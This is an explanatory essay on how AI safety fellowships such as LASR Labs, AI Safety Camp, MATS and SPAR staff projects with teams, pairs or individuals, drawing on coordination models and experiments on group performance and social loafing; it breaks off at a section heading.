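# Team, paired and individual research projects in AI safety fellowships

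## How fellowships staff their research projects

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program, usually about three months long, in which people who want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI do a research project supervised by someone who already works in the field. Participants are new to AI safety, but some have work experience. LASR Labs, a program in London, has taken undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics.

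One large difference between AI safety fellowships is how many participants share a project. LASR Labs puts three or four people on one paper. AI Safety Camp, which runs online, normally has three to five people on a project. MATS, based mainly in Berkeley and London, mostly has participants work alone or with one partner. LASR Labs lists MATS, PIBBSS, the Pivotal Research Fellowship and ERA as similar programs. It presents its own format as the one suited to publishing research, because every team has a paper to write, and contrasts this with programs that offer individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. It is hard to tell whether teams finish more research, partly because the programs differ in so many other ways.

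Programs also use different names for their participants. MATS calls them fellows (formerly scholars), SPAR calls them mentees, and AI Safety Camp calls them team members. Here, "fellow" covers all of them. A mentor is the experienced researcher who supervises a project (LASR Labs uses "supervisor"). A mentor stream is a group of fellows selected and supervised by one mentor or a few mentors acting together. A team project has three or more fellows and one shared output, and a paired project has two fellows. An individual project has one fellow responsible for it, usually with a mentor and often with outside co-authors. A stream is not necessarily a team, since six fellows can share a mentor while writing six different papers.

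### LASR Labs

The next round of LASR (London AI Safety Research) Labs runs full-time and in person from January 11 to April 9, 2027. People apply to the program rather than to a specific project, and are selected through a skills assessment and an interview. Fellows spend the first week, "week 0", studying and criticising a handful of possible projects. LASR Labs says it spends a week on this because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and learning to judge which ones are promising often takes many years. At the end of the week, the fellows state their project preferences and the staff match them into teams of three or four.

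LASR Labs fellows have some say over their topic but little over their teammates, because they give preferences for projects and are grouped with whoever else is assigned to the same one. The program admits people with a range of backgrounds, so a team could easily include a strong engineer with no research background and a physicist who has hardly trained a model.

Each team at LASR Labs has three or four fellows and a supervisor. Recent supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. LASR Labs also provides management and support. It advertises no lead role among the fellows, so they presumably have to settle most day-to-day questions between themselves as equals.

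They then have 12 weeks to write and submit one paper. It can be a conference paper, a workshop paper (workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, generally with a lower bar) or a preprint, which researchers post publicly without waiting for peer review. The team has little choice about the form of the output, but it can meet the minimum on its own because nobody has to accept a preprint.

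LASR Labs raised its stipend for living costs in London from £11,000 for the round that began in July 2026 to £15,000, or roughly £5,000 a month, for the January 2027 round. The January round also covers food, office space and flights.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp starts by taking proposals from would-be project leads, and the organisers help to improve them before deciding which to accept. For the eleventh edition, which ran from January to April 2026, they guaranteed at least one call to everyone who applied on time and judged only the revised proposal. They then published the accepted projects and opened applications for team members. Each lead reviewed the applications for their own project and had until December 21 to choose a team.

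LASR Labs forms teams through a matching process, whereas at AI Safety Camp the project lead chooses the team. The lead "guides" the work, in the camp's wording, and must take an active part in it for at least ten hours a week. To lead a research project, a person needs only to have done one year of a PhD or completed an earlier camp or another AI safety research program. The camp also welcomes more experienced researchers, but a lead may well have been a fellow a year before, while mentors at LASR Labs and MATS usually have research jobs in the field.

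AI Safety Camp's proposal template, which uses sample projects from the ninth edition, sets the normal team size at three to five people, including the lead. Teams can be larger or smaller if the project calls for it. The lead may recruit someone to handle administration but remains ultimately responsible for the team running well. In the template's example, if a member agrees to schedule meetings and doesn't do it, the lead must be ready to step in. The same applies to any task on which the whole project depends.

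This concentration of duties seems fairly recent. In 2024, AI Safety Camp required each team to have a research lead and a separate team coordinator, and every member to commit at least five hours a week. The template makes the administrative role optional. At least two of the 2026 projects that AI Safety Camp announced had co-leads rather than a single lead.

Fellows at AI Safety Camp work on their projects in their spare time. Teams meet once a week for 14 weeks and otherwise plan their own hours. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, a third-party events listing, gives an expected commitment of ten hours a week for all collaborators across 27 projects. The camp had no money for stipends when it called for project leads, and said that even a new grant would fund them only for participants living in low-income countries. For the twelfth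 edition, Remmelt Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked donors for a basic budget that would include up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

What a team must deliver depends on what its lead proposed. Leads state in the template what they will have produced by the end, and the suggested answers include a blog post, an academic paper, a code repository and a web tool. In 2026, one team planned to simulate markets in permits for large AI training runs and to produce a working paper and a checklist for regulators. Another hoped to write one or more posts about the assumptions behind predictions of human extinction. A third planned to start a YouTube channel and reach 1,000 subscribers. That team would add nothing to a count of papers per program, even if it did everything it promised.

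### Pairs in Neel Nanda's MATS stream

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is now the name of both a nonprofit and its fellowship. The fellowship admits people into mentor streams, which differ considerably. For the round that starts in January 2027, mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, applicants rank the streams they would like to join, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers. Applicants to the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI models, must also pass standardized assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, before they choose streams. The other tracks don't require these assessments.

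Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network), asks fellowship applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. The best 32 or so enter a five-week trial phase. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list copy of his call, lists February 2 to March 6 as the trial dates for the summer 2026 round and states that only some of the candidates would continue into the full program.

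In the round before that one, candidates spent the first three weeks of the trial preparing part-time by reading papers, going to talks and trying small projects together that lasted a few days. They spent the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs, and Nanda based his decisions largely on how the sprint went. About eight people continued to a 12-week in-person phase, where they again worked in pairs and each pair wrote a paper under his supervision. Many then stayed for an extension phase, extra funded time that fellows often use to complete a paper.

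LASR Labs spends a week choosing projects, while Nanda spends five weeks, plus the application task, choosing people. By the end he has watched each candidate do research with a partner, which is much better evidence of whether someone can collaborate than an interview. But only about one candidate in four gets through, based on work done in pairs, so a candidate's chances depend partly on their partner. Nanda warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful, though he adds that participants are generally cooperative.

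Other mentors also recruit from the trial. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, now works for him and runs his own stream. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Conmy planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda could not take on. In one earlier cohort, five candidates who did not reach Nanda's research phase found another MATS mentor that way.

### The other MATS streams

MATS fellows generally work on individual projects. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It told applicants that each fellow would work on an independent research project with guidance from one or more mentors, and that in some streams they might collaborate with other fellows. Having nearly as many mentors as fellows makes individual projects practical. A program with one mentor for every four fellows would have a strong reason to put all four on the same problem.

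MATS fellows commit 40 hours a week. The program has fewer formal requirements than LASR Labs, traditionally asking for a research plan halfway through and a presentation at a closing symposium. In the empirical track, by far the most common way into technical work at MATS, mentors scope projects to produce something concrete, such as a paper, a set of tests, a piece of software or a technical report.

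Streams vary widely in who decides what the project is. One mentor in MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* track makes the fellow responsible for driving the project and provides only high-level steering. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, mentors assign the direction and leave fellows freedom over tactics. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a stream in which most fellows work closely with one or two mentors on something that fits the mentors' ongoing research. Such a project is individual in the sense that no other fellow is responsible for it, but it belongs to a line of work that began before the fellow arrived and will probably continue afterwards.

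The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, matches each fellow with a mentor, and the two decide together on a project. The center expects a typical fellow to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Most of its fellows take on several projects during their stay, and some have several mentors.

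The Anthropic stream, a coalition of mentors who share one application process, uses a procedure much like week 0. Researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch too. For the autumn 2026 round, MATS gave fellows about a week to try out projects before submitting preferences. Assignments follow in the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker at its milestones, and other mentors can join. Some of these projects have several fellows, since MATS mentions daily meetings among "the peers on the project" without a mentor present.

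At least one autumn 2026 stream runs as a team. Its fellows all work on the same project, building monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). They attend the same two calls a week, and the mentor advises them to spend all of their working time on the project. If the stream takes three or more fellows, this is as much a team project as any at LASR Labs, although the mentor chooses the topic before anyone applies.

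Some streams have a strong group life but separate projects. In Team Shard, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud's stream, Turner meets each fellow separately every week. The whole team also has a weekly lunch and, in some rounds, lifts weights together. Fellows sometimes share a project, though a place in the stream doesn't guarantee a co-author. Two fellows from the same cohort credit the same paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in their testimonials.

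Few MATS fellows work alone, even on individual projects. A fellow with an individual project has a mentor, usually a research manager (a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles), and often a second mentor, and shares a workspace with many other fellows. However, no other fellow depends on the same paper for their own result.

### SPAR, and what else changes with team size

SPAR is a part-time, remote program in which mentors bring their own projects and recruit for them. SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* offers mentors help with research they already want to do. For spring 2026, SPAR listed more than 130 projects, typically requiring 5 to 20 hours a week, and did not require previous research experience. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, fellows do the research "with your team" and present it at an online Demo Day.

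Team size varies between SPAR projects. SPAR's 2025 material put the total work on a project at 5 to 100 hours a week. Five hours is one person at the minimum commitment. A hundred hours requires at least five fellows, even if each works the full 20 hours and the mentor contributes ten. SPAR therefore includes both individual projects and large teams, and a program-wide average would describe neither well. SPAR also described itself in 2025 as a volunteer program and required midterm and final reports.

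| Program | Fellows on a project | Who brings them together | Time | Pay | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, January 2027 | 3–4 | Staff, using fellows' project preferences | Full-time, 13 weeks including week 0 | £15,000 | One submitted paper; a preprint is enough |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | Normally 3–5, including the lead | The project lead | About 10 hours a week, 14 weeks | None | Whatever the lead proposed |
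| Nanda's MATS stream | 2 | Nanda admits about 8 people after a sprint in pairs | 5-week trial, then 12 weeks full-time | Stipend | One paper per pair |
| Other MATS streams, January 2027 | Usually 1, sometimes several | Matching on mentor and applicant rankings | 40 hours a week, 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Research plan and talk; usually a paper, tool or report |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | From 1 to 5 or more | The project's mentor | 5–20 hours a week, 3 months | None | Reports and an optional presentation |

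The larger teams in the table don't always have more hours to work with, because time commitments differ between programs. A three-person AI Safety Camp team working ten hours a week each has about 420 hours over its 14 weeks, and a five-person team has 700. A single MATS fellow has 480 hours and a pair has 960. A LASR Labs team has between 1,440 and 1,920 hours after week 0, if full-time there also means 40 hours a week. The smallest normal AI Safety Camp team therefore has fewer hours than a single MATS fellow, and it must use some of them for meetings.

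The total hours spent on a project can also grow after the program ends. For January 2027, MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months that pay $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants receive one. Six more months of full-time work would add about 1,000 hours to an individual project, bringing its total up to that of a LASR Labs team. AI Safety Camp also encourages teams that work well together to continue, but without pay.

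Funding pays for computing as well as people's time. A MATS fellow on a technical project can draw up to $16,000 a month for computing, while AI Safety Camp hoped to raise $1,000 per project for the whole of its twelfth edition. If an AI Safety Camp team produces a conceptual post and a MATS fellow produces experiments on large models, the difference may be due more to budget than to team size.

Selection differs just as much. Nanda selects fellows through a research task of 12 hours or more and a five-week trial. LASR Labs and most of MATS rely on tests and interviews, while at AI Safety Camp and SPAR each project's lead or mentor chooses from the people who applied to it. These projects can still be hard to get into; one SPAR project drew 249 applications in fall 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. But their leads and mentors are often looking for a specific skill that the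 project lacks, and they have much less evidence about applicants than Nanda does after five weeks.

For these reasons, comparing AI Safety Camp with Nanda's stream is nearly useless as a test of teams against pairs. Comparing LASR Labs with a MATS pair is better, since both programmes are full-time and paid, and both give fellows 12 weeks of project time with mentors from some of the same organisations. It would be better still to compare MATS streams that put all their fellows on one project with MATS streams that give each fellow their own, because the stipend and weekly hours are the same. However, the fellows chose their streams, and mentors who like teams may differ in other ways from those who don't.

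## Dividing the work and coordinating it

A team project makes most sense when a paper requires more work than one fellow can do in the time available. One facilitator of a course on technical AI safety guessed that for a typical four-author paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, three authors each work 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months. The fourth, a senior researcher, adds two to five hours a week. The total is roughly 800 to 1,100 hours, of which the senior researcher contributes about 35 to 87.

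A MATS fellow working alone can't do this much work in 12 weeks. At 40 hours a week, matching the three junior authors would take 20 to 26 weeks, so the fellow would finish two or three months into an extension phase. A pair would have 960 hours, which is within the range, and even a three-person LASR Labs team would have about 400 hours to spare. An AI Safety Camp team would run out of time, because at ten hours a week each, five people would need 16 to 21 weeks and three people 26 to 35.

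This is one person's guess about papers at a top conference, and it comes from an argument that newcomers shouldn't try to write their first paper alone. LASR Labs accepts a preprint, and many AI Safety Camp teams aim for a blog post, which can take far less work.

The estimate also slightly overstates the time one person would need, because it includes the time three part-time people spend coordinating. If each junior author spent three hours a week on calls and messages, that would total about 155 hours over the four months, most of which a fellow working alone could skip. Even without those hours, the paper would take one person 16 to 22 weeks of full-time work, which is too long for a 12-week project.

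### What each extra person costs

A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 working relationships, so two fellows have one, three have three, four have six and five have ten. A LASR Labs team of four fellows also has ten if its mentor counts as a member.

Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of members in a team of n needs to talk for an hour a week. Each member then spends n − 1 hours a week talking. If everyone works h hours a week, the team has n(h − n + 1) hours left for research.

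| Team size | Working relationships | Research hours left per week, at 10 hours each | Research hours left per week, at 40 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 114 |
| 4 | 6 | 28 | 148 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 180 |

When everyone works ten hours a week, a fifth member adds only two hours of research time, because coordination takes up the other eight. A sixth member would add nothing, and a seventh would reduce the team's total research time. A full-time team can grow to about 20 people before new members stop adding research time. Part-time teams therefore have more reason to stay small, yet teams in AI Safety Camp, which is part-time, are usually larger than those in MATS, which is full-time.

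Real teams can spend much less time talking than this. A weekly one-hour meeting takes the same time from each member however many people attend, though in a meeting of five each person gets about 12 minutes to speak. A team can also send most of its communication through a lead. A team of five, including the lead, could then manage with four working relationships instead of ten, but the lead would be part of all four. At one hour each, these would take four of the ten hours that AI Safety Camp requires from its leads. The lead is often the person who knows most about the subject, so the team would lose some of its most useful research time.

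A rule of thumb in software engineering, named after Frederick Brooks, is that adding people to a late project makes it later (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016, *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*). The usual explanation is that newcomers take up the time of people who already understand the project, and that some work can't be split. Fellowships seldom add people halfway through, so the time spent on newcomers matters mainly when a team replaces someone who has left, but work that can't be split is a problem from the first day.

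Psychologists use the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group's members could produce and what they actually produce. *The Task Space*, a large study of group tasks, cites Ivan Steiner's 1972 work on how prominent these losses are. One source of loss is coordination overhead, and another is that people may try less hard when they share a result.

### Which stages can run in parallel

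For example, a team might train a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model is lying. The team might want to know whether the probe still works after the model is trained further.

The first stage is to settle the question, and extra people don't speed this up much. If four fellows divide 40 papers between them, nobody has read them all, and somebody still has to notice that one paper already answers half of the question and another used a better test. The team also has to agree on what would count as the probe "still working", because every later stage depends on that definition. Programs can do much of this before the team forms. LASR Labs offers a handful of projects in week 0, and many MATS mentors choose the topic.

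The team then builds the pipeline, the code that loads a model, gives it questions, records its internal activity, trains the probe and scores the result. One or two people usually write the first version because its parts depend closely on each other. The rest of the team can collect true and false statements, set up the computing account or reproduce a probe from an earlier paper. Everyone needs to agree on details such as the data format before this work starts, or someone will have to redo it when the parts don't fit together. The team has to make these decisions even if coding agents write much of the code.

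The experiments are the easiest stage to divide. If the team wants to test five models after four kinds of further training, each fellow can take a few of the 20 combinations. However, the fellows must all use the same settings, or their results won't be comparable. They also share a computing budget. The first results often change the plan. If the probe fails on the first combination, it makes more sense to find out why than to run the other 19.

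During the analysis, team members can each plot their own results, but they have to agree on one conclusion. Suppose the probe fails on only one model. The fellow who ran that experiment can best find out whether a bug is the cause, but a teammate who repeats the run independently is more likely to catch a mistake the first person missed. Independent checking is one of the clearest advantages of having more than one fellow on a project, and a pair is enough to do it.

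The fellows can also write different parts of the paper at the same time, with one describing the methods, another covering earlier research and a third preparing the figures. The introduction has to wait until the team agrees on its main claim, and one person normally has to edit the whole draft for consistency. This edit tends to happen in the last few days before a deadline, when the other fellows can do little besides comment.

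The parts of a project that can't be divided limit how much time extra fellows save. Suppose a project takes 800 hours, and only one person can make progress during 300 of them. The other 500 hours divide perfectly. One fellow working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks. Two fellows would need almost 14 weeks, three just under 12, and four between 10 and 11. The second fellow saves more than six weeks, while the fourth saves only about one, and these figures don't include time spent in meetings. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on extra processors.

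The result depends heavily on the assumption that 300 hours of the work are indivisible. If only 100 were, a pair could finish in about 11 weeks. If 500 were, even four fellows would need more than 14 weeks, too long for a 12-week program at any of these team sizes. Choosing a project that splits well could therefore matter more than adding a person. The calculation is also too pessimistic in assuming that the other fellows are idle whenever only one can make progress. They can run extra tests or look for holes in the argument, so a larger team may produce a more thorough paper rather than an earlier one.

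### Experiments on team size

Comparing fellowship teams can't show how much time and effort teams lose to coordination, because the teams differ in so many other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning people to teams at random, but they have mostly used short tasks and teams of strangers.

Mao and colleagues used a task called crisis mapping, in which volunteers read messages from a disaster area and mark the damage on a map. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that hit the Philippines in 2012. Eighteen people worked alone. The others formed 29 teams of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each team had one hour to find reports of damage, record where each event had happened and check the entries. The workers could chat, but nobody told them how to organise themselves. Their pay depended on their own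 working time and their team's result.

Mao and colleagues scored each map against a list of 49 events they had checked, rewarding teams for finding more of them and penalising false entries. Larger teams made better maps. The gain per person seemed to shrink as teams grew, but the evidence for this was weak. People in the largest teams each did about 30% less work than people working alone.

A large team could beat a small one simply because it has more people, so the researchers also made artificial teams by pooling the maps of people who had worked alone. Small real teams generally did worse than artificial teams of the same size, but the largest real teams, those with at least 16 members, did better, scoring 0.535 on average against 0.348 for artificial teams of similar size. The pooled maps included more of the real events but also accumulated false entries, while people in a real team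 could see and correct each other's work. Many workers in the larger teams still complained that there were too many people to coordinate and thought smaller teams would have done better.

Fellowship teams are in the size range where people working separately tended to do better than teams. But four people's maps are easy to combine, whereas four separate research projects can't be combined into one paper. The study's teams also had only an hour to organise themselves and do the work, while a LASR Labs team could lose its first week to confusion and still have 11 weeks to benefit from what it learned.

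In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups become more useful as a task gets harder. Participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and the assignments had to follow rules such as "these two may not be neighbours". An easier version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a harder one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers first had 1,200 people do some of these tasks alone. They then randomly assigned returning participants to work alone or in groups of three, and got usable data from 234 individuals and 196 groups. Group members communicated by text chat, and all three could move students at the same time.

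To make the comparison fair, Almaatouq and colleagues matched each group with three people who had worked alone. They compared the group with a randomly chosen member of the three, and with whichever member had been best in the first phase on each of score, speed and efficiency (score divided by time). Groups were less efficient than these individuals on simple tasks but more efficient than any of them on the most complex task. The groups' solutions were better than the average individual's at every level of difficulty, but slightly worse than those of the person with the best earlier score.

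The researchers' records of every move showed that groups lost time after finding their best solution, because they kept trying alternatives and then took longer to agree to submit. This delay was about the same on easy and hard tasks. Compared with the fastest individuals, groups took longer to find their best solution on the easiest task but less time on the hardest. Only the hard tasks therefore offered enough benefit to outweigh the delay.

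Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest letting a leader decide when the task is finished, and saving the best solution so that the group can return to it. Both ideas apply easily to a research team. Someone has to be able to decide when to stop experimenting and start writing. An AI Safety Camp lead can do this, but at LASR Labs it may fall to the supervisor.

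However, these efficiency figures are based on elapsed time. Three people who finish in the same time as one fast individual use three times as much labour. Elapsed time is the relevant measure for a team with a 12-week deadline. A funder choosing between one project with three fellows and three projects with one fellow each should also consider labour, and groups look much less efficient on that measure.

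A smaller experiment with the same kind of task gave a different result. In *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), 85 people, mostly students, worked alone or in groups of three over video calls. On the easy tasks, groups got a perfect score on average and individuals got 94% of the maximum. On the harder tasks, groups got 90% and individuals 94%. The researchers conclude that group work helped on easy tasks and hurt on hard ones, but the difference on hard tasks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

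The evidence for this reversal is weak. Nederhand and colleagues had calculated that they needed 151 participants. The 21 people in each group condition made up only seven groups, and the analysis treated them as 21 separate cases even though each group gave one answer. Their hard tasks had eight students and eight rules, which is far easier than the hardest tasks in the earlier experiment. But the set-up also differed in a way that is relevant to research teams. One member shared a screen for the whole group, so three people probably couldn't work on the problem at once, as they could in the earlier experiment. A research team faces a similar limit when only one fellow can run the code.

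*The Task Space* gives reasons to be careful about generalising from room assignment to other tasks. The study had 1,231 people work on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but better than the best of an equal number of individuals on only five. Compared with that best individual, they ranged from three times worse to 60% better. The benefit of groups again grew with difficulty in room assignment, but it shrank with difficulty in a game of Whac-a-Mole.

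*The Task Space* also tested which features of a task predict how well groups do. The best predictor was whether the task has a demonstrably correct answer, which favoured groups. The next best was how much the task involves creative ideas, which also favoured groups, although this effect depended on whether people could verify the answers. Other useful predictors included whether the task splits into separate parts.

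Research has some of each kind of work. A teammate can show that a line of code is wrong or that a number in a table doesn't match the data, but it's much harder to show that a research question is worth three months. These results come from short tasks and may not apply to research. If they do, teams should help more with building and checking experiments than with choosing what to study. Giving teams a well-chosen set of projects would then spare them the part that groups find hardest.

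### Coordination problems at AI Safety Camp

Participants in an early edition of AI Safety Camp described several of these problems. Their teams prepared online and then spent ten days together in the Czech countryside. The 21 people who filled in the feedback form rated the ten days 4.48 out of 5 on average, and the preparation 3.33. Some found it hard to do mathematics or work together over video calls. In one team, people fell out of step because some were travelling or moving house. Another team lost momentum after it formed, and it wasn't clear who was responsible for getting it going again. One respondent suggested nudging most teams to choose a project manager. AI Safety Camp now addresses this directly by building each project around a lead.

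Other complaints were about how the teams had formed. One participant's team consisted of people whose preferences hadn't matched anyone else's, and they struggled because they had no common topic. Another respondent had avoided some groups because their topics described an interesting area but not what the group wanted to achieve, and wanted every team to have a clear research question before anyone joined. The current system comes close to that, since leads write proposals before they recruit. LASR Labs could still run into the first problem, because it also groups fellows by their preferences and someone may end up on a project that was nobody's favourite. But that team would at least start with a project that staff had prepared.

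The respondents mostly liked working in teams, rating their own team 4.43 on average. Of the 20 who gave an ideal team size, 14 chose four people and five chose three. One respondent preferred four because somebody would probably drop out. Another was struck by how much two people could get done in barely seven days. One participant found that being in the same place was vital for agreeing on what to do, but less important for the work that followed. If this is generally true, LASR Labs and MATS gain most from their shared offices in the first few weeks, when fellows are still settling the research question and building the pipeline.

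AI Safety Camp is now online and recruits worldwide, so some teams also have to work across time zones. In winter, 5 p.m. in London is 9 a.m. in California and 10:30 p.m. in India, so a team with members in all three places has about one convenient hour a day for a call. Outside that hour, a question that someone at the next desk could answer in a minute may wait until the next day. A fellow who works ten hours a week can easily lose a whole working session while waiting.

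Some teams at the 2023 camp changed direction. One team of six planned to study variations on an existing algorithm for AI systems that don't push a goal to its extreme, but spent most of its time discussing the theory behind the algorithm and published a post about that. Another team's lead brought a plan to train a language model by rewarding it for winning debates against itself, and the team's work uncovered fundamental problems with the plan. Changes like these are normal in research, and finding a flaw early can save months. A fellow working alone can change direction in an afternoon, perhaps after a call with a mentor, but in a team everyone has to accept the new direction and drop whatever they had built for the old one.

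Combining the pieces can also take longer than producing them. A team of five surveyed how human values arise at different levels, from the brain to social networks. Different people could read about different levels, but when the camp ended, the team still had literature to explore and results to integrate, and expected to need up to a few more months to finish its report. One member had also been writing a separate overview of a narrower question, the difference between wanting something and liking it, which was due out sooner.

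A later survey of former participants found few bad experiences, and those involved frustration with how projects had turned out and how teams were organised. Only 24 of about 250 people answered, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

One team at the same 2023 camp had 12 members, including its lead, which made 66 working relationships. The lead fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The team took on six main projects, an average of two people for each if nobody worked on more than one. A "team project" of that size is more like a MATS stream of paired projects than four people writing one paper at LASR Labs.

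## Free-riding, dropout and group accountability

Four fellows working as a team may produce less than four times as much as one fellow, even if they waste no time on meetings, because each may work less hard. A fellow who spends an extra evening on the paper gives up the whole evening but shares the benefit with three teammates. Economists call contributing less than your share for this reason free-riding. A team can also lose a member altogether. But teammates can push each other to keep working, and programs that use teams often advertise this as an advantage.

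### A model of effort

The psychology paper *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives an argument for why people free-ride, or make less effort, in groups. If n people divide a reward equally and can't tell who contributed what, each person gets back only 1/n of whatever they add, so their incentive to work should be proportional to 1/n.

To turn this into hours, the model also needs a cost of effort. Suppose a fellow works e hours a week and each hour adds b to the value of the paper. The hours cost the fellow ce²/2, where c is a constant. This makes each extra hour more costly than the last, since a tired fellow is giving up sleep or time with friends. An extra hour costs about ce and earns the fellow b/n, so the fellow keeps adding hours until the two are equal:

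e = b/(cn)

If b/c is 40, a fellow working alone chooses a 40-hour week. Each member of a pair works 20 hours, and each member of a team of four works 10, so the total is 40 hours whatever the team's size. Everyone in the team of four would be better off if they could commit to 40 hours each. Without that commitment, each gets only 44% of the net benefit of a fellow working alone.

This is much too pessimistic for a research paper, because all four fellows can list the whole paper on their CVs, whereas they would have to divide a cash prize. Readers often give the first author more of the credit, though. A fellow who mainly wants to reduce the risks from AI also gets the full benefit of a useful result, however many people worked on it. In this model, all four would work 40 hours if each received the full benefit of every extra hour they worked.

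Fellows can still free-ride when each of them receives the paper's full value, because extra hours usually add less as a paper improves. Suppose that n fellows each work e hours, and that each doubling of their total hours, ne, adds the same amount to the paper's value. An extra hour is then worth a/(ne) to each fellow, where a is a constant. Fellows work until this equals the burden of an extra hour, ce, so e = √(a/(cn)). Each fellow's hours still fall as the team grows, but in proportion to 1/√n.

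| Fellows on the project | Hours each if they divide the benefit | Team total | Hours each if all get the full benefit but returns diminish | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 28 | 57 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

In the second version, a team of four does twice as much work as one fellow, but each member does half as much. They could all easily think they were being reasonable, since the paper is coming along well and another evening's work would hardly change it. This seems most likely when a program's minimum is easy to reach. A LASR Labs team that has enough for a preprint has met its formal requirement, and a fifth experiment may matter only to the member who wants a conference paper.

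Both versions also assume that fellows care only about the paper. But fellows also want to learn, get a good reference from the mentor and perhaps win a place in an extension phase, all of which depend partly on their own work. Suppose half of the benefit depends only on each fellow's own work and the team shares the other half equally. In the first version of the model, each member of a pair would then work 30 hours instead of 20, and each member of a team of four 25 instead of 10. This requires the mentor to be able to see who did the work, which is easier with three fellows in one office than with five people who meet online once a week.

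### How much less people work in groups

Psychologists call the drop in effort when people work in groups "social loafing". The first evidence came from a rope-pulling study by Ringelmann. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, and eight people together pulled with 248 kg, about half of what their individual strength would predict. Some of this loss may have come from poor coordination, because people who pull at slightly different moments waste force. To remove that problem, Ingham and colleagues in 1974 had blindfolded volunteers pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. The volunteers pulled at 90% of their usual strength when they thought they had one partner and 85% when they thought they had between two and six.

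Latané and colleagues used noise instead, asking groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone or together. Pairs produced 71% of the sound pressure that their solo efforts predicted, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%. Voices can cancel each other out or peak at different moments, so the researchers ran a second experiment to isolate effort. They blindfolded 36 students and gave them headphones that played a recording of other people shouting. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed he was shouting with one or five others.

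| People shouting | Effort each if people follow the 1/n rule | Output per person in real groups | Output when the others were imaginary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% | 82% |
| 6 | 17% | 36% | 74% |

About half of the loss in real groups came from reduced effort and the rest from poor coordination. The drop in effort was far smaller than the 1/n rule predicts. Most of it occurred with the first partner, and adding four more imaginary partners reduced effort only slightly further. If fellows behaved like these students, a pair would lose nearly as much effort per person as a team of four.

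There are good reasons to expect fellows to behave differently. The students shouted because the experimenters asked them to, and they gained nothing from a louder group. They also shouted both alone and in groups, so they might have saved their voices for the trials where they could be measured individually. A full-time fellow with one project has nothing comparable to save effort for, but an AI Safety Camp fellow may well have a job or a degree where an extra hour is more certain to be rewarded.

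People also loaf on mental work. Latané and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which people evaluating poems and editorials reported putting in less mental effort when they were part of an anonymous group. In 1993, Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of social loafing and found a moderate effect across tasks and kinds of people, according to Simply Psychology's *Social Loafing in Psychology*. Consistent with this finding, effort dropped in the largest crisis-mapping teams even though their pay depended partly on results.

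The size of the effect should depend heavily on whether other people can see who did what. Latané and colleagues argue that people would have as much reason to work in a group as alone if the group could identify and reward each person's contribution. A research team can see who wrote the code for an experiment or drafted the methods section, but it's much harder to tell a fellow who spent ten hours following an idea that failed from one who gave up after two.

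Simply Psychology describes an experiment by Norbert Kerr in which people who believed their partner was capable but lazy sharply reduced their own effort, even when the task needed it. Psychologists call this the "sucker effect", because people don't want to be the one who does all the work. It could be a serious problem for part-time teams, because a fellow who can spare only five hours a week during exams looks much like a free-rider to a teammate working fifteen, who may then cut back too.

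Latané and colleagues also compare two kinds of collective farm. Soviet farm workers produced 21% of the country's farm output by value on private plots that took up less than 1% of its farmland, which strongly suggests free-riding on the shared land. But on Israeli kibbutzim, where members also shared the results of their work, cows gave 21% more milk in 1963 than those in the rest of Israel's herds. Differences in crops, equipment and breeding could explain much of both figures. Still, the kibbutz figure suggests that people who share a reward sometimes work hard anyway. The same may be true of fellows, since most join a program because they care about its purpose.

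### Why a team may keep people working

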